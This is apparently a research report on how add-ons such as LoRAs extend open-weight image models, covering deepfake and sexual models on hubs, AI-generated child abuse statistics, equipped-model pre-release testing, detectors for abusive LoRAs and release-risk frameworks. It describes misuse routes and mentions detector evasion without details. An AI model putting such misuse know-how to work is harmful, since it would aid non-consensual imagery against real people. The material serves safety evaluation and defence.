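In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 models that users had shared on Civitai by January 2025. About 94% of the files there were adapters. Roughly 30% of the models were tagged "anime", and the most used group of tags was for characters from series such as *Dragon Ball* and *One Piece*.

Fan art was probably one of the main uses of add-ons, but the models' tags don't separate sexual drawings from non-sexual ones. The tag "woman" appeared on 29% of models, often together with tags such as "sexy".

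Hawkins and colleagues sorted a smaller sample of 15,349 models by hand. They built the sample by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names and leaving out those with few downloads. From Civitai they included only LoRAs. They then noted which models had names that advertised sexual content and which models aimed to depict an identifiable person. The table gives each group's share of models and of downloads.

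| Models and hub | Sexual: share of models | Sexual: share of downloads | Real person: share of models | Real person: share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, Civitai | 3.3% | 3.4% | 11% | 8.5% |
| FLUX, Civitai | 5.3% | 12% | 35% | 21% |
| Stable Diffusion, Hugging Face | 4.6% | 9.3% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| FLUX, Hugging Face | 3.4% | 12.6% | 14.5% | 3.3% |

Across both hubs, about 90% of the Stable Diffusion models and 69% of the FLUX models fell into neither group, though some of them may have had a sexual purpose that wasn't clear from their names. Models of real people made up a smaller share of downloads than of uploads, so counting uploads alone exaggerates their popularity.

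One ordinary, useful add-on can be downloaded more than many abusive ones combined. The 186 FLUX models of real people in the Hugging Face sample had a total of about 76,000 downloads a month. The camera-angle LoRA for Qwen-Image-Edit later had twice as many.

### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues also collected every model on Civitai with the tag "Celebrity". They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads since the hub's launch in November 2022. They call these models deepfake variants because nearly all were meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. About 80% were LoRAs.

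The count depends on makers tagging their own models correctly, but Wagner and Cetinic reached a similar number using a different marker. They found 33,804 adapters, 15% of all those on the hub, flagged in Civitai's records as imitating a real person.

Hawkins and colleagues found that 96% of deepfake variants target women, based on the 2,083 models of real people in their hand-sorted sample. They judged each subject's gender from the name. Of the 100 most popular "Celebrity" models, 97 depicted women.

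Some of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of the subject's consent in any model description they examined.

It is harder to tell how many of these models people used for sexual images. Only 0.2% were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Makers had a reason to hide a sexual purpose, since Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people. The researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. The 15 million downloads measure access to tools for imitating real people. They don't measure the number of abusive pictures or victims, since someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it.

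The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 uploaders, half of whom had shared only one. The most active uploader had shared 975, but banning that account would have removed less than 3% of the models.

### Sexual images and paid requests

Wagner and Cetinic also examined the ratings of more than 40 million images on Civitai. The share rated above the safest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The next level up includes revealing clothing and violence, so the images in that 80% were not necessarily pornographic. The figures cover only images that people chose to post on Civitai.

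In a sample of about 40,000 images, a classifier found roughly six women for every man. It estimated sex and age from appearance, so the ratio is approximate.

Requests are more direct evidence of what people want. Civitai lets users offer a reward, called a bounty, for a model or image. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. LoRAs were the most common request (2,984), followed by finished images (1,475).

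The researchers used Civitai's ratings, an AI model and some human checks to sort the requests by theme:

- About 48% sought sexual or other adult content.
- About 30% concerned fictional characters.
- About 6% sought non-sexual pictures of real people.
- The remaining 16% or so concerned clothing, scenes, art styles and other subjects.

The share of adult content depends on the definition. By Civitai's ratings alone, 43% of the bounties were adult content, a category that includes partial nudity and graphic violence. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged pictures in only 31% of the bounties that included them.

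Of the 323 bounties that sought pictures of real people, 289 targeted women. Only 24 were openly sexual. Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for real people, warning that users could make only non-sexual images of the person. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual bounties but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones (58%).

The rewards were small, averaging $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for others. They totaled about $27,000, though some users also arranged payments elsewhere. Most people who make add-ons for strangers on Civitai therefore probably have motives other than money, or earn their money off the site.

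### A search for prohibited uses

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) looked for models that their makers advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. They searched eight hubs for 99 keywords, such as "NSFW" and "weapon", and used GPT-5 to classify the results based on their descriptions. By the end of May 2026, they had identified 23,947 such models, about 95% of them LoRAs.

Because the keywords came from the hubs' lists of prohibited content, the results can't show what share of all add-ons is harmful. The search also missed models with innocent descriptions. Wang and colleagues counted each version of a model and each copy on another hub separately, so the number of distinct models is lower. In a check of 500 models, about 88% of GPT-5's labels were correct.

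Wang and colleagues also defined "prohibited" broadly, combining the rules of seven hubs, so a model could count even if its own hub allowed it. About 76% of the models fell under sex and nudity, and 38% under infringement of intellectual property, with some in both groups. The earliest examples include models for drawing Pokémon and Naruto characters, which other studies might count as fan art. Only 935 models, or 4%, fell under imitation of real people.

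The study's two best-known percentages need their denominators:

- **Copies on other hubs.** Of the 23,947 models, 9,760 (40.76%) were copies that a hub had taken from elsewhere. But 8,318 of these were on a single archive site, where every model is a copy. On the other seven hubs, about 9% of the models were labelled copies.
- **Models that outlived a ban.** The archive site still listed 997 models that Civitai had removed. This is 11.99% of the models found on that site, but only about 4% of all those in the study.

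The second figure doesn't measure how many banned models disappeared. To estimate that, researchers would need to get a list of everything Civitai removed and check how much of it was still available.

Download counts miss some use because two companies also offered 3,930 of the models through online services, where customers could use them without visiting a hub or downloading anything.

However, using a flagged model isn't necessarily harmful. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that included at least one flagged model, and judged 15 of them to be designed for harmful services. Many of the rest were general tools for running or training image models, and 240 had too little documentation to classify.

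### Civitai's rule changes

Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Such bounties continued to appear, and some were still on the site when the researchers wrote their paper.

Wider restrictions followed in 2025:

- **April.** 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content, along with content about self-harm. It also stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people, and made such content harder to find.
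- **May.** Civitai lost its card processor and paused card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company partly attributed the ban to new rules in the United States and Europe.
- **July.** Another large hub temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

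Wang and colleagues dated the April changes to 23 April. The next day, the archive site received a batch of flagged models from Civitai that made up almost half of all the flagged models that appeared on the eight hubs that month. The researchers suggest that makers moved their work in response to the new rules, but other users copying models in bulk would produce the same pattern.

The April rules had little visible effect on new uploads to Civitai. Users added 451 flagged models in April and 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence about the ban on imitating real people, because models that did so were a small part of the study.

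The May ban removed far more models. Wagner and Cetinic found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439. Growth probably explains much of the difference, because users added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024 alone, and five more months at that rate would have brought the total to about 46,000.

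404 Media used the researchers' list of deleted models to find more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, where volunteers had reuploaded them. At least a tenth of the deleted models were therefore still available. The volunteers gave them generic names, so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. A moderator who reads only names and descriptions would also miss them, which is one reason to screen the weights themselves.

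The ban probably made these models harder for casual users to find, and it ended their promotion on the largest hub for such files. But none of these studies measured whether people made fewer abusive images afterwards. Existing copies kept working, and people could still train new models on their own computers.

### AI-generated child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, publishes several figures that measure different things.

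| What the figure counts | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images and videos that IWF analysts assessed as realistic child sexual abuse | 8,029 | 14% more than in 2024 |
| AI-generated images only | 4,512 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| Reports to the IWF that contained realistic AI-generated abuse | 491 | 193 in 2024 |
| Reports from children who believed that someone had faked or altered a sexual image of them | 397 | 420 in the first half of 2026 |

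The first row comes from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the second from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, the third from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the fourth from CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

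The apparent growth depends greatly on the measure. From 2024 to 2025, images and videos together rose by 14%, while reports rose by 154%. One report can contain many images, so the two counts can grow at different rates. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) gives a 260-fold increase for videos alone.

The figures count only what people reported or analysts found, so they may miss material that offenders generate and keep on a home computer. Investigators also find it increasingly hard to tell AI-generated images from photographs (Desmarais, 2026), so they may mislabel some images.

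In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts reports to its CyberTipline. Most reports come from online companies, so the totals depend partly on how hard those companies search for abuse. Adding these totals to the IWF's figures would mix reports with individual images and could count the same material twice.

None of these figures measures how much abuse came from open-weight models. An image may carry no reliable record of the program that made it. Offenders can use a downloaded model, a closed service or an app built only to undress people in photographs. Such an app may run an open-weight model, so knowing which app someone used may not reveal what kind of model made the image. The children's reports also cover ordinary photo editing.

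Closed services have also produced sexual images of real adults. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation found explicit material on the platform of Grok, xAI's closed AI system. Developers who control a closed model may still fail to prevent abuse.

### How much did the add-ons contribute?

Add-ons clearly mattered for people the base model had never learned to depict. The tens of thousands of models of real people on Civitai show that many users wanted to depict particular individuals. The base model may already be able to partly reproduce a famous person's face, in which case an add-on contributes less.

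The add-ons' contribution to sexual content in general is less clear. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of their flagged models and 18 base models on 34 prompts for harmful images. An AI judge scored the results for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07. The flagged models averaged 3.42 on prompts for the kind of content they advertised, or 3.49 with the trigger words their makers recommended.

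The increase of about 0.4 points suggests that the base models could already produce much of this content. But the comparison may understate what add-ons contributed. Wang and colleagues used the hubs' definition of a base model, which includes popular community retrainings of SDXL, and more than half of the flagged models that named their base used one of two such retrainings. The "base" scores therefore probably include changes that third parties had made. The prompts also did not test likeness to a particular private person, which many of the most worrying add-ons provide.

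Wagner and Cetinic compared original and modified models by giving the prompts "woman" and "man" to Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and the ten most popular full models on Civitai, most of which were modified versions of those two. Across the models, the women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original models showed some of this bias, but the popular modified versions showed more. Some of those versions specialised in sexual content, so the test shows what users chose to download rather than what fine-tuning usually does.

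A better base model can also make the same kind of add-on more attractive. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX.1 came out. By December, 44% of new FLUX LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that FLUX.1 made deepfakes more accessible. The timing supports this, though the hub was also growing for other reasons. If they are right, the harm came from the combination of base model and add-on, so it makes little sense to divide the blame between them.

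Newer image editors can make a separate likeness add-on unnecessary, since the user can upload a photograph. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the European watchdog AI Forensics, in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. A tool on the site may run a developer's original model or a modified one, so this result alone doesn't show where the ability came from.

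Police records could help separate these contributions. When investigators seize an offender's computer, they could record which base model, add-ons and online services the person used. A large sample of these cases would show how often offenders relied on add-ons, although it would include only people the police had caught. Researchers could then test similar tasks on harmless subjects, with and without the add-ons, to estimate how many of the images the base model could have produced alone.

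## Could tests before release have revealed the gains?

Developers could have found many of the later gains before release, using methods that were already public. Other gains depended on inventions that came after release, so no earlier test could have included them.

### Why the early tests missed them

Testers tried only text prompts, so they missed img2img, which starts from a rough picture. Stability AI could have tested img2img in August 2022 with the same weights, because it needed no extra training and researchers had published the underlying procedure, SDEdit, in 2021.

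The tests before release also covered only the unmodified model, so they missed DreamBooth. Google published that method three days after Stable Diffusion came out, too late for Stability AI to use it. But Gal and colleagues had published Textual Inversion earlier the same month, so the idea of teaching a model one new subject was already public.

Averaging scores over generic captions hid gains like those from a character LoRA. If an add-on raises scores by d points on a share p of the test prompts and doesn't change the rest, the average rises by p × d. A LoRA that adds 50 points on 10 prompts out of 10,000 raises the average by 0.05 points, too little to notice. Even that small rise is unlikely on COCO captions, which describe ordinary scenes rather than particular cartoon characters.

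ControlNet is different because it did not exist until February 2023. By November 2022, Stability AI knew that a model could learn to follow a depth map, since it had trained one itself, but it could not easily have known that an outsider would soon do the same in five days with one gaming graphics card.

The table shows which add-ons a well-informed tester could have tried before three releases. It also includes InstantID, which came out after SDXL.

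| Add-on | When the method became public | Stable Diffusion v1, August 2022 | SDXL, July 2023 | FLUX.1, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| img2img | 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DreamBooth | 25 August 2022 | No, but Textual Inversion was available | Yes | Yes |
| Character LoRA | 2021 for language models, December 2022 for Stable Diffusion | Only by analogy | Yes | Yes |
| ControlNet | February 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
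| InstantID | January 2024 | No | No | Yes |

Testers of the first Stable Diffusion had a fair excuse for most of these misses. That excuse covered few of them by the time of SDXL and none of the five by the time of FLUX.1. Testers in 2024 would still have had to adapt each method to a new architecture, but outsiders had a LoRA working within a week.

It is easier to foresee that an add-on is possible than to predict how well it will work. Gal and colleagues, for example, saw little risk of forged pictures with Textual Inversion, but DreamBooth produced closer likenesses within weeks. It would have been harder still to predict that users would upload more than 30,000 models of real people to a single hub.

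### A test with the add-ons attached

A better test would measure the model as people are likely to use it a few months after release. It could work like this:

1. The developer writes down the tasks, the scoring method and a limit for each risky task before anyone sees a result.
2. Testers run the candidate model bare, using every kind of input it accepts, including uploaded pictures.
3. They take the best add-on of each kind from the previous generation of models and refit it to the candidate. This usually means training again with the published method.
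4. They score the equipped versions on the same tasks, including sensible combinations, such as a likeness LoRA with a pose module.
5. They run the best combination again on new prompts. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so the first result tends to be too high.

The testers need fixed budgets of money and skill, or the result will depend on how hard they try. One budget could represent a hobbyist who follows public guides for a day and spends $20, ten times what one hosted service charged to train a FLUX.1 LoRA. Another could represent two specialists with a month and $2,000. At an assumed price of $2 per A100-hour, the 600 hours that Zhang and colleagues needed for their more demanding ControlNets would cost $1,200, leaving $800 for failed attempts.

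The larger budget matters even if few users have it, because one specialist can train an add-on and share it with everyone. It must also be large enough for methods that improve slowly at first, such as ControlNet.

Refitting add-ons to a new model takes time, but developers already give some outsiders early access. LoRA training tools supported FLUX 3 Image Klein on the day of its release, which suggests that toolmakers had time to prepare. Safety testers could use the same access. They would probably still underestimate the gains somewhat, because rushed add-ons can be poor, as Shipley found with the first IP-Adapter for FLUX.1.

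The uplift at a budget b and a date t is the best equipped score minus the bare score:

uplift(b, t) = max S(M + a) − S(M)

Here M is the base model, S is the score on one task, and a ranges over all the add-ons, alone or combined, that fit within budget b and use methods public by date t. The formula takes the maximum because users can try several add-ons and keep the one that works best. Using no add-on is also an option, so uplift is never negative. A larger budget or a later date never lowers uplift, provided the older methods stay available.

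### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to know how easily its new model could imitate a private person. A volunteer agrees to be the subject, and testers generate one picture for each of 100 harmless prompts. The score is the number of pictures in which people who know the volunteer recognise the face. The developer has set a limit of 50. These numbers are invented.

| Version tested | Score | Uplift | Compared with the limit of 50 |
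|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model, with a written description of the volunteer | 20 | – | 30 below |
| With a LoRA, on the hobbyist's budget | 48 | 28 | 2 below |
| With a LoRA and a refitted face adapter, on the specialists' budget | 65 | 45 | 15 above |

The bare model would score well below the limit in a test, but the equipped model exceeds it. With 100 pictures, the 95% margin of error for the equipped model's score of 65 is about 9 points, so its true score is probably between 56 and 74, still above the limit. The hobbyist's score of 48 has a range of about 38 to 58, so the testers would need more pictures to tell whether the true score is above or below the limit.

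### Back-testing and the margin for unknown methods

Nobody has shown that such a test predicts what happens after a release. Researchers could check it on past models, whose later gains are known. For SDXL, they would use only the methods that were public in July 2023, refit them on fixed budgets and record the best score. They would then score the best add-ons that people had made for SDXL after six, 12 and 24 months. The difference, or shortfall, is the part of the later gain that the test would have missed.

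The main danger is that today's researchers know which methods succeeded. In a test meant to recreate the conditions of March 2023, they might choose ControlNet and ignore rivals that looked just as promising that month. A fixed rule would help, such as taking the three most downloaded add-ons of each kind on the chosen date.

Published results suggest that how far tests fall short of later results varies greatly between tasks. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, a tester who had only the original ControlNet would have scored 15.5 points lower on pose accuracy than Lyu and colleagues later did with the same base model. For likeness from one photograph, newer add-ons did not beat InstantID on similarity to the target, so the shortfall on that measure after 2024 would have been about zero.

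A forecast should therefore add a margin to the equipped score, based on past shortfalls for the same kind of task. One simple choice is the largest shortfall found so far. If the next release resembles the earlier ones, the chance that its shortfall exceeds the largest of n earlier ones is

1 / (n + 1)

With six past releases, that is about 14%. There are too few major model families to support a much more confident margin. The estimate also assumes that the next release will resemble past ones, which would be false if there were a real breakthrough.

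Adding a margin to test scores also can't account for abilities that nobody thought to test. AnimateDiff, for example, let image models generate video clips, and testers could not have predicted this by adding a margin to a still-image score.

### What language-model developers have tried

Language model researchers have been thinking about this problem for longer. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 survey covered five kinds of improvement made after training: giving a model tools, better prompting, software that guides it through several steps, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Some improved models as much as a more than twentyfold increase in training compute would have. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because developers have built many of these techniques, such as tool use, into their own models. Image model developers have similarly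 built in editing and the use of reference pictures.

OpenAI went further in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss language models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas, biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and they trained it to solve practice hacking challenges.

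The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test was effectively an equipped-model test, and its main idea also applies to image models. OpenAI had far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result is more informative than a typical user's test would be. OpenAI also compared its model with other open-weight models after modification, and Black Forest Labs had no such comparison for FLUX.2.

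The test should be quicker for image models, because a LoRA takes minutes to train and people can judge a likeness at a glance. But image developers would have to cover more cases. OpenAI could concentrate on two areas with established tests, while image add-ons have changed layout, likeness, editing, speed and motion. Much of the harm also involves particular people whom testers can't identify in advance. Testers can use volunteers' faces instead, as long as the base model can't already reproduce them.

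OpenAI's test did not account for methods invented later, so it gives a worst case only for the techniques available in 2025. For developers of image models, testing for one of the worst uses may itself be a crime, an obstacle OpenAI did not face.

### The law on testing for CSAM

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the purpose and even if the attempt fails. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* notes that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws. These exemptions do not protect testers from stricter federal law.

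The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that the most useful step would be a narrow federal safe harbour, a law that lets companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Department of Justice could also publish a letter promising not to prosecute such work. In 2022, it similarly announced that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under an anti-hacking law. A letter would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could withdraw it.

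Britain has gone further, though its new law does not by itself make testing legal. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (November 2025), the Home Office minister David Hanson wrote that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. He argued that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

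The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a defence for people whom it authorises to test technology. That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers must still make the regulations. They can attach conditions, charge fees and create fines for testers who break the rules. Until the regulations exist and the government has authorised a tester, the ordinary offences apply. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

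The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to create CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), producing the images was already illegal, but models fine-tuned to produce them were not. The factsheet adds that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers whose models they misuse.

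The new offence is one of those the testing defence can cover. Regulations could therefore allow an authorised tester to examine abusive adapters as well as base models, and perhaps to modify a model for a test. Even if that becomes legal, training a model on abuse images would reuse pictures of real victims, so there is a strong case for harmless substitutes wherever they are informative. For example, Stability AI used adult nudity as an indicator, and Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses.

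### Gaussian probing

Another approach is to examine an adapter without making any pictures. Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-protection organisation Thorn, published a method called Gaussian probing in April 2026. They attach a LoRA to its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the values inside the network as it removes the noise. They never turn the result into a picture. The LoRA's fingerprint is the average of those internal values:

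Φ = (1 / mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Here νⱼ is one of m random noise arrays, T is the number of denoising steps, and Hₜ is the set of values at a chosen layer during step t. A simple classifier then learns to tell the fingerprints of harmful LoRAs from those of harmless ones.

The researchers first trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, with varied settings, and tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1 [dev]. A classifier based directly on the LoRAs' weights did better in some of these tests, but it had partly learned to recognise the datasets the pictures came from, which would be little use on a model hub.

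The researchers also tested LoRAs from Civitai, where those for adult content tended to make larger changes to the weights. The weight-based classifier relied on this difference. When they rescaled the changes to a standard size, its AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose from 0.924 to 0.943. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful LoRA scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

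For the main test, authorised organisations held LoRAs that offenders had specialised for CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them. The test compared these with about 1,000 LoRAs from Civitai that covered ordinary and adult content. The last column gives the highest miss rate, at 95% confidence, consistent with finding every LoRA in a random sample of that size.

| Base model | CSAM LoRAs tested | Found | Ordinary LoRAs wrongly flagged | Possible miss rate |
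|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | All | Under 1% | Up to 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | All | Under 1% | Up to 8% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 74 | All | 4.2% | Up to 4% |

Finding all 126 is impressive, but the samples are small and may not represent what offenders make. The classifier also flagged 2–4% of the adult LoRAs as CSAM. Some of those flags may be correct, since nobody knows exactly what those LoRAs were trained on. For FLUX.1, security and computing constraints limited the researchers to four noise arrays per LoRA instead of 512, which may explain some of the false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the results as evidence that the groups are separable and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

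False alarms matter more on a large hub, where very few uploads are likely to be abusive. As an invented example, suppose a hub receives 100,000 LoRAs in a month and 20 of them are specialised for CSAM. A detector that finds all 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 1,020 flags, of which only about 2% would be correct. Moderators could not settle the doubtful cases by generating pictures, so they would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history or a second detector.

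### Reading the weight change directly

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a second method in July 2026. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, do not run the model at all. They start from the change BA that a LoRA makes to a weight matrix. In a simplified case, this change is

BA = γ · w aᵀ

The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change, w is what the LoRA adds to the layer's output, and γ is the strength. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, recovers the direction of w at any strength. In a real LoRA, it finds the direction of the strongest change. The researchers join these directions across layers into a list of 12,480 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and train a simple classifier on these lists.

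Africa and colleagues worked only with harmless substitutes. They trained 957 LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 300 of them on synthetic faces of children, young people or adults, and the rest on subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes. The table compares the AUROC of their method with that of their own version of Gaussian probing.

| Task | Leading direction | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
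| Telling apart child, youth and adult faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Telling apart seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the second score to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to capture something the other misses. Reading the weights directly also takes far less computing power, because it needs no graphics processor.

The age classifier made no confident mistakes on 627 LoRAs that had nothing to do with age. In another test, the researchers trained LoRAs that showed a person's apparent age only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The classifier still recognised those trained on children with an AUROC of 0.96. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade the method, but withheld the details.

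Detecting that a LoRA depicts a child does not establish abuse, because the detectors should also flag a LoRA that someone trained for family portraits. Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee success on LoRAs that combine children with sexual content. Each detector also works for only one base model, and each test LoRA had only one subject, whereas LoRAs on hubs can mix several.

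### Why descriptions are not enough

Both methods would matter less if uploaders described their files honestly and fully. Africa and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image LoRAs on a large model hub to find out how much the descriptions reveal. Only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% had a record of little more than the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can also edit or remove this information.

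The survey can also inform tests before release, because it shows what a realistic add-on looks like. About 69% of the LoRAs were for FLUX models, 18.5% for SDXL and 4% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Almost half had rank 16. Testers who refit LoRAs of that kind to a new model would be following common practice.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, search for the prompt that best reveals what a LoRA has learned. The search generates no images, but the last stage does, using a shortlist of prompts. The method could help moderators find undisclosed celebrities or copyrighted characters, but it is unsuitable where generating the image would be a crime.

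Gaussian probing and the UK institute's method both need an adapter to examine. They can help a hub screen uploads after a model's release, but they cannot forecast how well a future adapter will work or how much effort it will take to make. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether anyone can assess a base model this way from its weights alone. Before release, a new model's only adapters are those its developer and early testers have made, so a forecast still depends on training harmless adapters and measuring what they add.

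## How should expected gains enter the decision to release?

A company that runs an image model as a service can tighten a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model within hours, but it can do none of this to copies of published weights on other people's computers. A developer that waits too long can still publish later, but if it publishes too soon and someone then invents a harmful add-on, that add-on will work on every copy already downloaded.

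Waiting also has drawbacks, because artists and researchers go without the model in the meantime and a rival may publish something similar anyway. The fact that a release can't be undone is therefore a good reason to estimate the likely gains before publishing, but it doesn't justify never publishing.

### Asking for evidence of marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond existing models and tools. They propose six steps, which they apply to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII):

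1. **Name the threat.** Individuals and online groups make sexual images of celebrities and people they know.
2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can limit the spread of such images, and a nonprofit coordinates the removal of known ones.
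4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** People can fine-tune open-weight models to depict a specific person, and non-experts can easily use the result once someone shares it.
5. **Ask how easy it is to defend against.** Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on models tailored to make NCII is.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released.

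Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed "considerable marginal risk at present" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but little for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. They also found that six of seven earlier misuse studies had not completed all the steps in their framework for assessing marginal risk.

Most of the added risk in step 4 comes from fine-tuning and sharing, so testing the base model alone would have missed it. The tens of thousands of models of real people on Civitai support this.

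Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't settle a release decision. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, leaves out the downsides of not releasing, and covers only known risks.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict weights at that time, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act. The capabilities of the leading closed models would be one warning sign, since open models tend to catch up within months or years.

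Monitoring usually comes too late to affect the decision to release the model being monitored. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of a risk might appear only after a model's release. Uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai jumped in the month FLUX.1 came out. Black Forest Labs could have used that information when deciding whether to release FLUX.2 over a year later, but it could no longer recall FLUX.1.

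The NTIA report also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. SDXL has 3.5 billion, and the FLUX.2 [klein] models have between 4 and 9 billion. NTIA noted that size can be a poor guide to performance, especially for text-to-image models. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025.

### Small steps and a moving baseline

A release's marginal risk depends on the baseline. NTIA counts only risks beyond those from weights already in wide circulation. This makes sense for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little if people can download an equally capable one. But small increases can add up over a series of releases. If R₀ is the risk at the start and Rₙ the risk after n releases, then

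Rₙ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)

Suppose developers score how well a hobbyist could imitate a private person, from 0 to 100, and treat any increase under 5 points as negligible. If each of eight releases adds 4 points, each one passes, but together they raise the score by 32. Each release could come from a different company that truthfully says a rival's model is almost as risky.

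NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise "to distribute an unsafe open model". A developer could partly address this concern by reporting two comparisons. Comparing its model with the best open-weight model available today shows what withholding it would prevent. Comparing it with the best open-weight model from a fixed date, such as January 2024, shows how much risk all releases since then have added.

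The comparisons should include add-ons for the older models as well as the new one. People may have been making add-ons for an old model for years, while a new one has few on its first day. The first add-ons for a new model may also work poorly, as the early ControlNets for FLUX.1 did. A release may therefore add little risk at first and more later.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also points out that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow. It proposes "delta evaluation triggers". For image models, a developer might decide in advance to repeat its tests whenever a new kind of adapter passes 10,000 downloads. The developer couldn't recall the weights, but the results could inform hub rules and its next release.

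### Safety margins and staged access

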